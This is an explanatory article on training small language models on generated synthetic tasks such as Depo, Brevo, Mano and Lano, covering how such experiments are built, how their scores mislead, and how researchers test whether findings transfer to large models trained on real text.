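# Training small language models on synthetic tasks, and what carries over to real training

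## Why train small models on made-up data

A synthetic-task laboratory is a set of controlled experiments in which researchers train language models on data from a program that follows fully known rules. The models are small, mostly under 100 million parameters. The data, such as biographies of invented people, sums about imaginary zoos, and strings of brackets, look little like text from the internet. Because the researchers wrote the program (the generator), they know exactly what each model saw in training and can change one thing at a time. They use these experiments to study how language models store facts, how they come to reason, what later training changes in them, and which network designs learn best. Researchers have to test separately whether the answers also hold for the models that people use.

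### How developers build a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, a kind of neural network that turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a weight for every earlier token and adds in their contents in proportion to those weights. The second, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the network converts the result into probabilities for the next token.

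The adjustable numbers in all these layers, called the model's parameters, start out random. In training, the model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. The loss is the sum of −log *p* over all positions, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) sets out the full equations on a single page. The training program nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole body of text.

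Developers train language models in stages. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of its training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely text from the web, followed by mid-training on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering. Mid-training has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the word for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually shorter than pretraining and on more specialised data. After one more stage, for long documents, the Olmo team had a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave reliably as an assistant.

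Post-training supplies that behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a reward program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For a sum, the reward can be 1 if the final number is right and 0 if it is wrong. Between these two steps, the Olmo team also trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. They turned one base model into an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which first writes a chain of thought (the intermediate steps in ordinary text). Silent reasoning is whatever a model works out inside the network without writing steps.

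### Why causes are hard to find in real training

When a new model solves problems that its predecessor could not, its developers usually can't tell which change made the difference, and outsiders have even less information. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual rating of AI companies, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies disclosed least about their training data and computing power. Publishing the data helps, but a dataset of six trillion tokens is too large for anyone to read.

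A dispute over Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, illustrates the problem. In 2025 researchers reported that reinforcement learning raised these models' mathematics scores even when the rewards were random, which at face value meant that the reward hardly mattered. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of faulty rewards, puts the gain at 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones.

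In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the test problems had been in the pretraining data. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a standard test, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, did so in 3.8%. Neither model could complete any problems this way from a newly released test. The team then wrote a program to generate new arithmetic problems and repeated the reinforcement learning on those. Correct rewards gave steady gains, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement.

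This is good evidence that leaked problems played a part, but weaker evidence that they explain everything. Long chains of arithmetic differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new, and Gupta and Joshi still list three competing explanations and leave the question open. If the researchers had generated the pretraining data themselves, they could have checked whether it contained the test problems.

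The stages of training also interact. Some researchers hold that reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities the base model already has, while others report that it creates new ones. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) attribute much of this disagreement to uncontrolled pretraining. If researchers don't know what the base model was trained on, they can't tell what a later stage added. The paper therefore uses a model with 100 million parameters and separate generated data for each stage.

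Two training runs that differ only in their random starting values or the order of their data end with different scores, and this seed noise can hide a real improvement. The usual remedy is to repeat the runs, but repeating full-size training runs takes a lot of compute. Seed noise is one reason Allen-Zhu (2025) gives, in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, for using synthetic data to compare network designs.

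Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports costs for both kinds of experiment. The table compares them with the cost of a production model, meaning one that a developer trains for use. The research runs in the middle rows are pretraining runs on real text, done to answer a research question.

| Kind of run | Example | GPU-hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory run | Largest models have 12 layers | 10–128 (H100) | Allen-Zhu, Part 4.2 |
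| Research run | 1.3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | about 7,000 (H200) | Allen-Zhu, Part 4.2 |
| Research run | 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | about 40,000 (H200), roughly $100,000 | Allen-Zhu, Part 4.2 |
| Production model | Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion parameters | about 1.4 million (H100), roughly $2.75 million | Ettinger and colleagues |

The last row is for 56 days on 1,024 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour. The H200 is the more powerful chip, so the gap in compute between laboratory and research runs is somewhat wider than the gap in GPU-hours. Allen-Zhu estimates it at a factor of 100 to 1,000. The 64 research runs in Part 4.2 took about 1.2 million GPU-hours, enough, by the same estimate, for between 10,000 and 100,000 laboratory runs. Because of the expense, Allen-Zhu tried each design at two or three learning rates (which scale the weight updates during training) rather than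 repeating runs with new random seeds.

Developers of production models run many experiments. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) calculated in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that the whole development of Olmo 3 took 8.34 million GPU-hours, 82% of which went to trial runs, searches for good settings and failures. Most of that effort goes into finding a training recipe that works, which a team can do without learning why it works.

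### The laboratory idea and its history

Here is a complete problem from an early laboratory:

b = −a; d = −c; c = +b; a = +1

To find the value of every letter, one has to start at the end, where a is 1, and follow the chain to get b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1. A short program can produce such puzzles without limit by choosing the letters and signs at random and shuffling the clauses. With ten clauses or more, there are well over a billion different puzzles, so a model that solves new ones has not simply memorised them. The program also lets researchers set the number of reasoning steps.

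The puzzle is called LEGO, for "learning equality and group operations". Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022) used it in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* to compare BERT, in which every layer has its own parameters, with ALBERT, which applies one layer repeatedly. They trained both models on chains of twelve variables but supplied answers only for the first six. BERT did only somewhat better than guessing on the seventh variable, while ALBERT was nearly perfect on the seventh and eighth. Both had the same puzzles and supervision, which suggests that the design made the difference. This makes sense because following a chain means repeating one operation. Allen-Zhu likens this kind of experiment to the frictionless planes and vacuum chambers of physics, which remove disturbances so that a simple regularity can be seen.

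The method grew out of linguistics. In 2020 Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky pretrained networks on music, computer code and artificial sequences, and found that the networks then modelled Spanish reasonably well. Ri and Tsuruoka (2022), in *Pretraining with Artificial Language*, designed their own languages, whose "words" were numbered opening and closing brackets. In one language the pairs could cross, and in another they had to nest, as clauses do in a sentence. After pretraining, the researchers froze the network, trained only a new English vocabulary, and measured how well the network predicted English. Nested brackets helped more than crossing ones. Pretraining on tokens drawn independently at random could give worse results than no pretraining at all, presumably because the network had learned to ignore context. Pretraining on real languages still worked better than pretraining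 on any of the artificial ones.

LEGO, also from 2022, shifted attention from language to reasoning. From 2023, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li expanded the approach into a series, *Physics of Language Models*, with parts on language structure, reasoning and knowledge, and later one on architecture. According to the abstract of the *Physics of Language Models* tutorial at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2024, the aim is to find laws that hold for all large language models, not just for one version of GPT or Llama. Other groups studied other skills. Wang and colleagues treated planning as the search for a path through a small network of points, and found that transformers did poorly when a route required joining segments that had appeared only separately in training. Research in the older linguistic line also continues. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reviews that work and trains language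 models briefly on abstract generated data before the real text, a technique now often called pre-pretraining.

### What AI safety could gain

Researchers can check whether a model is safe by testing its behaviour or examining its insides. Tests cover only the situations that someone thought to try, and fully explaining a network with billions of parameters is hard. Understanding how training works would add another kind of evidence. A dairy can vouch for its milk partly by recording the temperature and time of pasteurisation, because the effect of heat on bacteria is well understood. Similarly, if researchers knew which training produces which capability, and what fine-tuning leaves in place, they could judge a model's safety partly by how it was trained.

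When a developer fine-tunes a model to refuse requests for dangerous technical advice, the training may remove the model's ability to give that advice, or it may add a wrapper, a small change that leaves the ability intact but alters what the model does with it. The refusals look the same in both cases, but a little further training might undo them if the ability is intact. *Represented but misread* (2026) bears on this question in larger models. It compares six open base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions, and concludes that post-training changes how the models read out what they represent. The developers of three of the six had released copies from each stage of post-training, which made it possible to follow the change stage by stage.

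This kind of assurance requires an honest record of the training, which most companies do not publish, and laws linking training to capability that hold for large models. Safety is also not the main motive for all of this research. The abstract of the ICML tutorial lists more transparent systems as one aim, alongside more powerful systems and progress towards artificial general intelligence. A finding about which data produce a skill is as useful for teaching a model the skill as for preventing the model from learning it.

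### The doubt about small models and clean data

Small models trained on clean, made-up data may learn differently from large models trained on real text. A data generator covers only the skills its author thought of. Real text mixes thousands of skills, some common and some very rare, and a network has to fit them all into the same parameters. A large model may also reach an answer using something it learned from unrelated text, which the small model never had.

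Models can also learn shortcuts from clean data. Zhang and colleagues found that the BERT models in the LEGO experiments often jumped to the last value in the chain and worked inwards from both ends, instead of following the chain in order. This is possible because the puzzles use only plus and minus signs, so counting the minuses gives the final value at once. These models scored very well on puzzles like those they had trained on but failed on steps beyond those.

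Synthetic data can also include plenty of examples of the skill under study, which web text may not. In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu found that models with 8 billion parameters could barely answer a simple two-step question after training on a trillion tokens of real text, although far smaller models learn longer chains of steps when their synthetic training data contain them. Results on synthetic data show how readily a network learns from such examples, but not whether ordinary pretraining will teach the same skill.

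So each finding needs a test at scale, and the results so far are mixed. Allen-Zhu reports that most of the predictions about architecture from synthetic tasks held in research runs with models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. One was the benefit of Canon layers, an addition that takes little compute and mixes each token's numbers with those of the three tokens before it. Results for pre-pretraining have been weaker. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) tried four kinds of synthetic data and found that training on them never did better than spending the same compute on natural language. By contrast, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that the benefit persists in larger runs, though the grammatical explanation for it does not hold up. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) gives five large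 pretrained models the same tasks as small transformers trained from scratch, to see whether theoretical predictions about transformers apply to both.

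## Building the laboratory

In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu compares network designs on five invented tasks. The paper shows each step in building a synthetic-task laboratory, from choosing a skill to interpreting the scores.

### Choosing a skill

Each task should test one skill and as little else as possible. Allen-Zhu applies four criteria, all chosen for comparing designs.

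The task must not be shallow, meaning easy for a network with one or two layers. Copying is too shallow, because a one-layer transformer can copy a list of 500 tokens if it represents each token by 128 numbers, and a two-layer transformer can do so with 16. Deep networks build complicated features out of simpler ones, layer by layer, and copying requires little of this. Excluding shallow tasks means that plain retrieval gets less attention, although it matters in practice and some designs are bad at it.

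The model must also reason silently, without writing out its steps. A model that can take four steps inside the network and writes out eight such stages covers 32 steps in all, but in Allen-Zhu's view only the four silent steps reflect the network's design. This criterion excludes the written reasoning that current models rely on for hard problems, so the tasks don't test how a model divides a problem into stages or notices a mistake and goes back. Other laboratories allow written steps. In the path-finding experiments of Wang and colleagues, for example, the model writes down every point on its route.

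The tasks don't emphasise length generalisation, the ability to handle inputs longer than any in training. Scores for it vary with the random seed and the order of the data, and designs tuned for very long texts can do worse on ordinary ones of about 4,000 tokens. This choice excludes long documents and long working sessions. Allen-Zhu argues that systems usually condense long inputs before the careful reasoning starts, but this is an assumption about how people will use models.

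Finally, the skill should matter outside the laboratory. Adding ten-digit numbers does not qualify, because a model can use a calculator. (Llama 3 70B gets 452,352 + 547,647 wrong, but Allen-Zhu attributes such errors to a lack of examples, not to the model's design.) This criterion is the most debatable. Someone studying how networks learn procedures might choose long addition precisely because the correct procedure is known.

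### Writing the generator

Depo tests how many steps a model can follow silently. The program draws some names at random and arranges them in a circle, so that each name has exactly one successor:

K → R → B → T → M → K

It then cuts the circle into pairs, each consisting of a name and its successor, and shuffles them:

T M, K R, M K, B T, R B

The question comes last, and might ask which name lies three steps after R. The pair R B leads to B, B T leads to T, and T M leads to M, so the answer is M. The model has to produce M immediately after the question, without writing B and T first. The pairs are shuffled so that the model can't find the answer by counting along the list. Every name occurs exactly twice, so the model can't use frequency either.

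The real puzzles are much larger. In one version, Depo1, a circle has up to 375 names of one or two tokens, and questions take up to eight steps. In Depo2, a circle has up to 125 names, and questions take up to 16 steps. Each name in Depo2 is a string of five to seven tokens from an alphabet of four, so the model also has to work out which tokens form a name.

Brevo tests breadth by giving the model a list of dependencies among up to 110 items and asking it to name everything that a given item depends on, directly or indirectly. Each item in the answer must come after everything it depends on. The first must therefore depend on nothing else, so the model has to work out the structure before it starts writing the answer.

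Mano combines memory with calculation. All its arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after division by 23 counts, and each operator stands before the two things it applies to. The expression

\+ × 7 5 − 3 9

means (7 × 5) + (3 − 9). That comes to 29, so the answer is 6. The longest expressions have 16 operations. The model has to learn the tables for adding, subtracting and multiplying, 1,587 entries in all, from solved examples and keep them in its parameters. A further task, Capo, measures how many facts from made-up biographies a model can store.

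Lano tests whether a model can learn a context-free grammar from example strings alone, without being given the rules. Each rule in such a grammar replaces one symbol with several others. The grammar is "context-free" because a rule applies wherever its symbol occurs, regardless of the symbols around it. In a grammar of English, a sentence might become a noun phrase and a verb phrase, the verb phrase might become a verb and another noun phrase, and so on until only words remain. In Part 1 of the series, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li invented grammars that work the same way but have no meaning. Their program starts from a single root symbol and applies randomly chosen rules in six rounds, producing a string of a few hundred 1s, 2s and 3s.

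These strings are locally ambiguous, which means that a short stretch does not reveal how its symbols group together. One of the grammars has these rules for the last round, among others:

8 → 3 3 1
9 → 3 3
9 → 1 1

The symbols 3 3 1 could be a complete 8, or a 9 followed by the beginning of another group, such as 1 1. Only later symbols can resolve the ambiguity, and similar ambiguities occur at higher levels, where small groups combine into larger ones. Matching brackets is much easier, because a closing bracket always belongs to the last one still open. English was also too easy. Sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English, average 28 tokens, and a network with about 100,000 parameters could learn their grammar.

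The textbook way to parse an ambiguous string is dynamic programming, which solves small problems first, stores the answers and combines them. For each stretch of the string and each symbol, the parser records whether that symbol could have produced that stretch. Write DP(*i*, *j*, *a*) for the statement that symbol *a* could have produced everything after position *i* up to position *j*. If the grammar has a rule *a* → *b c*, then

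DP(*k*, *i*, *b*) and DP(*i*, *j*, *c*) together imply DP(*k*, *j*, *a*).

The work of parsing a string grows with the cube of its length, so a string twice as long takes about eight times as much work. A person who knew all the rules might need half an hour and scratch paper to parse one string.

### Setting the mix of difficulties

A model trained on Depo learns to follow one step, then two, then three, so the training data need examples at every level. The program draws the number of steps evenly from one to the maximum, but it draws small circles more often than large ones. The probability of a circle with *n* names is proportional to 1/(√*N* + *n*), where *N* is the largest size allowed. If *N* is 225, a circle of three names is about 13 times as likely as a circle of 225.

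When the training data skips intermediate difficulties, learning becomes late and erratic. According to Allen-Zhu, a model trained on one-step and three-step questions but no two-step ones may still learn to follow three steps, but only after long exposure and at an unpredictable point. Which model looks better then depends on small chance differences in training.

Allen-Zhu calls this grokking. The word comes from *Grokking* by Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), who trained networks on small, fixed sets of generated examples. In some cases the networks fitted their training examples while still guessing on new ones, and reached perfect accuracy on the new ones only much later. The smaller the dataset, the more training this took. A model trained on Depo has no fixed set of examples to memorise, so its delay has a different cause. In both settings, though, whether a model appears to have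 learned the task depends on when training stops.

*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that grokking occurs in a simple linear model, and that suitable training settings can lengthen the delay or remove it. More data does not always help. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) points to experiments on parity, the task of telling whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, in which models learned the rule from smaller datasets but failed to learn it from a larger one in the same training time.

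A good mix of training examples may not be enough. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on facts about 500 invented people with 20 kinds of relation between them, and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of Jennifer's instructor?" For two-step questions, 20,000 examples were enough. Three-step questions needed ten times as many, and four-step questions a hundred times as many. Mixing easier questions in with the four-step ones did not reduce the number needed. When the researchers taught the two-step questions first and introduced the longer ones in stages, five times the two-step amount was enough.

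In that laboratory, the order of the examples mattered more than the mix, probably because the 20 relations can combine in 160,000 ways over four steps. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps, the model learned four-step questions from the base amount of data. Depo has only one relation, "comes next", so the number of combinations doesn't grow with the number of steps. A fixed mix may therefore work for Depo but fail for skills in which each step can be one of many kinds.

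### Training the models

The generator produces new examples throughout training, so examples almost never repeat. In Part 1, each GPT-style model trained on 4.9 billion tokens, and the hardest grammar allows more than 10⁸⁰ different strings. With a fixed dataset, a model might fail because it had too few examples, and an endless supply rules that out. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried a fixed set of 100 million tokens and reached similar conclusions.

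In Depo and Brevo, only the answers count towards the loss, while in Mano and Lano every token does. The rest of a Depo or Brevo puzzle is largely random, so the model could gain little by learning to predict it, and leaving it out of the loss halves the training time for Depo.

| Task | Skill | Hardest setting | Loss on | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depo | Following a chain | 375 names and 8 steps, or 125 long names and 16 steps | Answers | The right name |
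| Brevo | Tracing many dependencies | 110 items | Answers | Every dependency, in any valid order |
| Mano | Calculating from memory | 16 operations | All tokens | The right number |
| Lano | Learning a grammar | Strings of up to 1,000 symbols | All tokens | A string with no errors |

Some designs need a higher learning rate than others, so a comparison at a single rate can be unfair. Allen-Zhu trains each Depo model at four learning rates, from 0.0003 to 0.002, and keeps the best score. Each design is tested at three levels of difficulty and in four sizes, with 8 or 12 layers and 512 or 768 numbers per token, so one version of Depo takes 48 runs per design. All the designs are trained on the same examples in the same order. The models are small, but the longest Depo1 runs cover about 29 billion tokens.

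### Reading the scores

If one design reaches 90% on a task and another reaches 5% after the same limited number of training steps, the weaker one might still have learned the task with more steps. Allen-Zhu therefore treats these scores as a measure of how fast a design learns.

Yao and colleagues' results on three-step questions show how much the stopping point can matter. By step 5,000, a model with 20 times the base amount of data had reached 100%, while a model with ten times the base amount was at 10%. By the end of training, the smaller dataset gave an average of 94.6%, so most of the 90-point gap had disappeared. Learning speed still matters because training time is limited, but a low score is weak evidence about what a network could learn with more training.

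Accuracy also leaves open how a model finds its answers. One way to look inside is a linear probe, which tests whether the numbers in a network contain a particular piece of information. The researcher freezes the trained network, records the list of numbers *h* that it computes for a token, and trains a separate, very simple function to predict the information from *h*. For each possible answer *a*, the function computes a score

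*w*ₐ · *h* + *b*ₐ,

which is a weighted sum of the numbers plus a constant, and it picks the answer with the highest score. Such a function can work out very little for itself. If it predicts well, the network has probably done the work already.

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to test whether their models had learned the grammar. For each symbol in a string, the probe predicted which group the symbol belonged to at each level. The models were never shown these groups in training. For one of the better transformers on the hardest grammar, the probe was right in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the level. For an untrained network with random parameters, it was right in 45% to 71%, which shows how much a probe can extract from a network that has learned nothing. The main probe combined the numbers from all positions in the string, but at the last symbol of a group, a probe that read only that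 position and its immediate neighbours was also accurate.

In a variation, the symbols 1, 2 and 3 each stood for a set of words, with 300 words in all, and the model saw only the words. It learned similar internal numbers for words from the same set, much as it might learn from ordinary text that certain words are nouns.

The attention patterns are a second kind of evidence. When a parser reaches the end of a group at position *j*, it has to look up what it stored at the end of the previous group, at position *i*, to join the two. If a transformer parses this way, attention should run from *j* back to *i*. Tokens at some distances receive more attention whatever they contain, so Allen-Zhu and Li first subtracted the average attention for each distance. The remaining attention was strongest between the ends of neighbouring groups, as dynamic programming requires.

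This is good evidence that the models represent the grammar, but it doesn't prove that they run the textbook algorithm. Dynamic programming has a great many variants, and Allen-Zhu and Li do not claim to have identified one. They also trained a transformer whose attention was a fixed average over earlier tokens, so it could not attend selectively to the ends of groups. The full probe recovered the groups from this network about as accurately, again in 93% to 100% of cases. The best models with learned attention produced valid strings more reliably on the hard grammars, so the attention pattern seems to help, but a network can represent the groups without it.

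### How the results can mislead

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so a researcher also has to change the information and see whether the answer changes. Yao and colleagues did this with a model that had learned to answer four-step questions. At the last token before the answer, their probes could identify every person in the chain. The researchers ran the model on one question and, at a single layer, swapped in the numbers from another question whose chain differed in only one person. If the model relied on that person at that layer, the probability of the right answer should fall. Swapping the first person had its largest effect in layer 1, swapping the second had an effect mainly in layers 2 and 3, and swapping later people had an effect in deeper layers. So the model looked up the people one after another. This technique, called activation patching, gives stronger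 evidence than the probes and attention patterns in Part 1 because it tests what the model relies on.

Depo leaves room for shortcuts, as LEGO did. In the five-name circle above, M is three steps forward from R but only two steps back, so a model could reach it in fewer steps than the question seems to require. This shortcut doesn't help with short chains in a circle of 225 names, and Allen-Zhu tests only on circles of the largest size.

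Dividing the test questions by what they require also helps. Wang and colleagues grouped their test routes by how much a model would have to combine separate pieces of its training data. The separate scores showed that the transformers had difficulty joining segments, which a single average had hidden. Their network of 100 points had no test routes in the hardest group, so a high score on it could not show whether a model had this weakness.

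In Lano, a model could score 100% by producing the same valid string every time. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore also measured variety, using the logic of the birthday problem. If 20,000 random draws contain no repeats, the pool probably holds hundreds of millions of items. On the hardest grammar, they estimated that a model could produce at least 400 million different structures, far too many for it to be repeating a small stock of memorised strings.

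Models trained only on clean data can handle errors poorly. When Allen-Zhu and Li randomly replaced 15% of the symbols at the start of a string, models trained on perfect strings completed it correctly only about 30% of the time. Including strings with errors in the training data raised this to between 60% and 82%, depending on the kind of error, and having errors in a tenth of the strings was enough. Those models had learned to distinguish correct text from text with errors. When sampled freely, they continued a faulty beginning with more mistakes, which experiments using only perfect strings would not reveal.

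Some tests are too hard or too easy to separate the models. The two-step question in Part 4.2 was too hard, because nearly all of the larger models that Allen-Zhu trained scored within five points of the 33% expected from guessing. A popular retrieval test, which hides an odd sentence about a "magic number" in 500 tokens of ordinary text, was too easy, and all 24 combinations of size and design scored above 99%. When the task was to recall one of five ordinary sentences about birth years, scores ranged from 72.5% to 100%.

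A laboratory needs several levels of difficulty because a difference between architectures may appear only on harder tasks. On Brevo with 70 items, the largest transformers scored 92% both with and without Canon layers. With 110 items, they scored 65% with the layers and 53% without.

The effect of luck is harder to remove. On Mano, smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, even though Allen-Zhu trained each model eight times, with two seeds at each of four learning rates. Chance partly determines when a model moves on to longer expressions, so one lucky run can make a design look better than it is. Testing twelve combinations of size and difficulty reduces this risk somewhat, because the same design is unlikely to get lucky in most of them. But keeping the best of several runs biases the comparison towards designs whose scores vary widely between runs. Yao and colleagues instead averaged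 three runs with different seeds. In Part 1, Allen-Zhu and Li ran each pretraining experiment only once and used the computing time to test more grammars and settings.

Even a reliable failure can have more than one explanation. Mamba2 is a design that does without ordinary attention and carries what it has read forward in a memory of fixed size, its recurrent state. On Depo2, it struggled to reach 99% even on questions of one or two steps. The obvious suspicion is that its memory is too small, and Allen-Zhu checked this with a short calculation. A puzzle with 75 pairs contains 150 names. If there are at most 2,500 possible names, each takes log₂ 2,500, or about 11.3 bits, to record, and the whole puzzle takes

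2 × 75 × log₂ 2,500 ≈ 1,693 bits.

Mamba2's memory holds 128 × 768 numbers in each of 12 layers, or about 1.2 million. That is roughly 700 numbers for every bit needed to store the puzzle. Even with a million possible names, the puzzle would take only about 3,000 bits, so Mamba2 did not fail for lack of memory.

A model with enough room may still not learn to use it well. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that the model makes small errors when it stores and retrieves the pairs, and these add up along the chain. If each step independently succeeded 95% of the time, a chain of eight steps would succeed about 66% of the time.

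## Testing whether a laboratory finding holds in real training

### Effect, size and cause

If Allen-Zhu's account of Mamba2 holds for larger models trained on real text, Mamba2 should look up information in a passage less reliably than a transformer does. The gap should be wide, because transformers followed chains two to four times as long as Mamba2 did on Depo. The errors should come from imprecise storage and retrieval, not from a shortage of memory. A test could support one of these predictions without the others. For example, a large Mamba2 model might do badly because its developers chose a poor learning rate, and the predicted effect would then appear for an unrelated reason.

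A laboratory finding can therefore transfer in effect, in size or in explanation. Many laboratory papers predict only a direction, which leaves no size to check. The explanation is usually the hardest part to test, because researchers have to change the supposed cause and leave everything else alone, or else look inside the model. Four verdicts cover the possible outcomes:

- Confirmed: the effect appears in research runs or production models at about the predicted size (if the laboratory predicted one), and a test of the cause supports the laboratory's explanation.
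- Partly confirmed: the effect appears, but its size or cause differs from the prediction or remains untested.
- Not found: a test sensitive enough to detect the predicted effect did not detect it.
- Not yet testable: nobody has run a suitable test, or the models available cannot show a difference either way, for instance because they all score near guessing.

A conclusion about whether a finding carries over applies only to the scales researchers have tested. An effect that appears at 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens could still disappear in a production model trained on fifteen times as much text.

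### Tests from cheapest to most expensive

The test that needs the least compute keeps the small model and replaces the synthetic task data with simple English. A common choice is TinyStories, a collection of short stories that language models wrote in the vocabulary of a small child, and researchers have used it to check laboratory results on fine-tuning. Training still takes little enough compute to repeat with many seeds and to vary one factor at a time. If the effect persists, it does not depend on the rigid format of the synthetic tasks. But the test doesn't show whether a larger model, or one trained on a wide mixture of text, would behave the same way.

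Fine-tuning a production model on synthetic facts also takes fairly little compute, and it tests a full-size model. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. One of their datasets has a hundred comparisons between things that don't exist, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Each appears in ten training examples with varying opening words. The researchers then asked the model whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. They used nonsense words to avoid any overlap with Gemini's pretraining data, and without fine-tuning the model scored close to chance. For comparison, they also put the training facts in the prompt and asked the same questions.

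They ran the same comparison on invented celebrities from an earlier study by Lukas Berglund and colleagues. After fine-tuning on sentences that gave the name before the description, Gemini almost never chose the right name for a description. It did worse than guessing because it tended to choose names that had followed a description elsewhere in the training data. With the whole dataset in the prompt, it was nearly perfect. So the model could reverse statements in its prompt but not the same statements learned through fine-tuning.

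This effect varied with the data. The gap was smaller for the nonsense comparisons, and in a larger dataset, with 110 categories of animals and objects under nonsense names, the fine-tuned model reversed facts somewhat better than chance. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model could also infer the answer from related facts. For example, a model that has read "birds include eagles" and also that eagles have wings can guess that an eagle is a bird. Performance improved a great deal when the researchers had a language model write out reversals and other inferences from the training facts, and added these to the fine-tuning data.

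This kind of test is weak evidence about pretraining, because the model is trained on the new facts for a few hundred steps after it has already learned almost everything else. The nonsense words may also lower the scores. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, Gemini did worse even with the facts in its prompt. They also tested only one model.

Some developers release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Testing these shows when a skill appears and takes very little compute, but the developer has already fixed the data, design and settings. As Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hubble*, observation alone often can't show whether a model memorised a sentence because the sentence was simple or because the training data repeated it. Researchers can learn more by resuming training from a checkpoint with their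 own material added. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, provide software to do this with two generations of Olmo models. Resuming takes much less compute than a full run, but it can't show what would have happened if the material had been there from the start.

Wei and colleagues put synthetic and other test material into the pretraining data. Their eight main models cover every combination of two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of web text (100 and 500 billion tokens), and text with or without the inserts. The inserts include passages from books, chats, benchmark questions and made-up biographies with nine details each, such as a birthplace, a university and an email address. The researchers randomly chose how many times each item would appear (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256), so they could measure the effect of repetition separately from the effect of the wording.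 They also removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the inserts, to keep the number of exposures accurate. Including repeats, the inserts totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus, and they did not lower the models' general scores.

For the same number of copies, the 8B model memorised less when it trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. Larger models needed fewer copies than smaller ones to memorise the inserts. In six further 1B runs, the inserts appeared during only part of training. The final model had forgotten inserts that appeared in the first quarter. When the inserts appeared in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when the same inserts were spread over the whole run.

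*Hubble* also tests knowledge augmentation, which means stating the same fact in many different wordings. After 16 identical copies of a biography, the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens could almost always supply a missing detail when given most of the biography, but it did much worse when given only the name. When the number of copies was high, an 8B model trained with reworded biographies answered from the name alone more accurately than the model trained with identical ones, as laboratory work predicts. Rewording did not help with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, where a model trained with paraphrases of the questions still failed on the originals.

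These research runs use Llama-style networks and real web text, so they are much closer to practice than laboratory experiments are. But Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the longest *Hubble* run. The runs also take substantial compute. At the rate in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, about 5,200 H200 GPU-hours per billion parameters per trillion tokens, training an 8B model on 500 billion tokens would take about 21,000 GPU-hours.

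Several experiments can share one training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk carried out ten while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, and changed only 1.8% of the data. For one experiment, they replaced 0.09% of the tokens with synthetic school mathematics problems from the *Physics of Language Models* laboratory. The model became much better at such problems than a comparable model trained without them. Like the small laboratory models, it also solved some problems that needed more steps than any it had trained on, though this effect was slight. Five other experiments repeated earlier studies, and all reproduced the original findings.

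Experiments in a shared run could interfere with one another. Wei and colleagues checked for this by training three 1B models with only one group of inserts each, and the results matched those of the combined run. Bordt and Pawelczyk resumed training from checkpoints to test for interactions and found them negligible. A shared run works for questions about data because each experiment changes only a small part of the text. A change to the network's design affects everything the model learns, so it needs a separate run.

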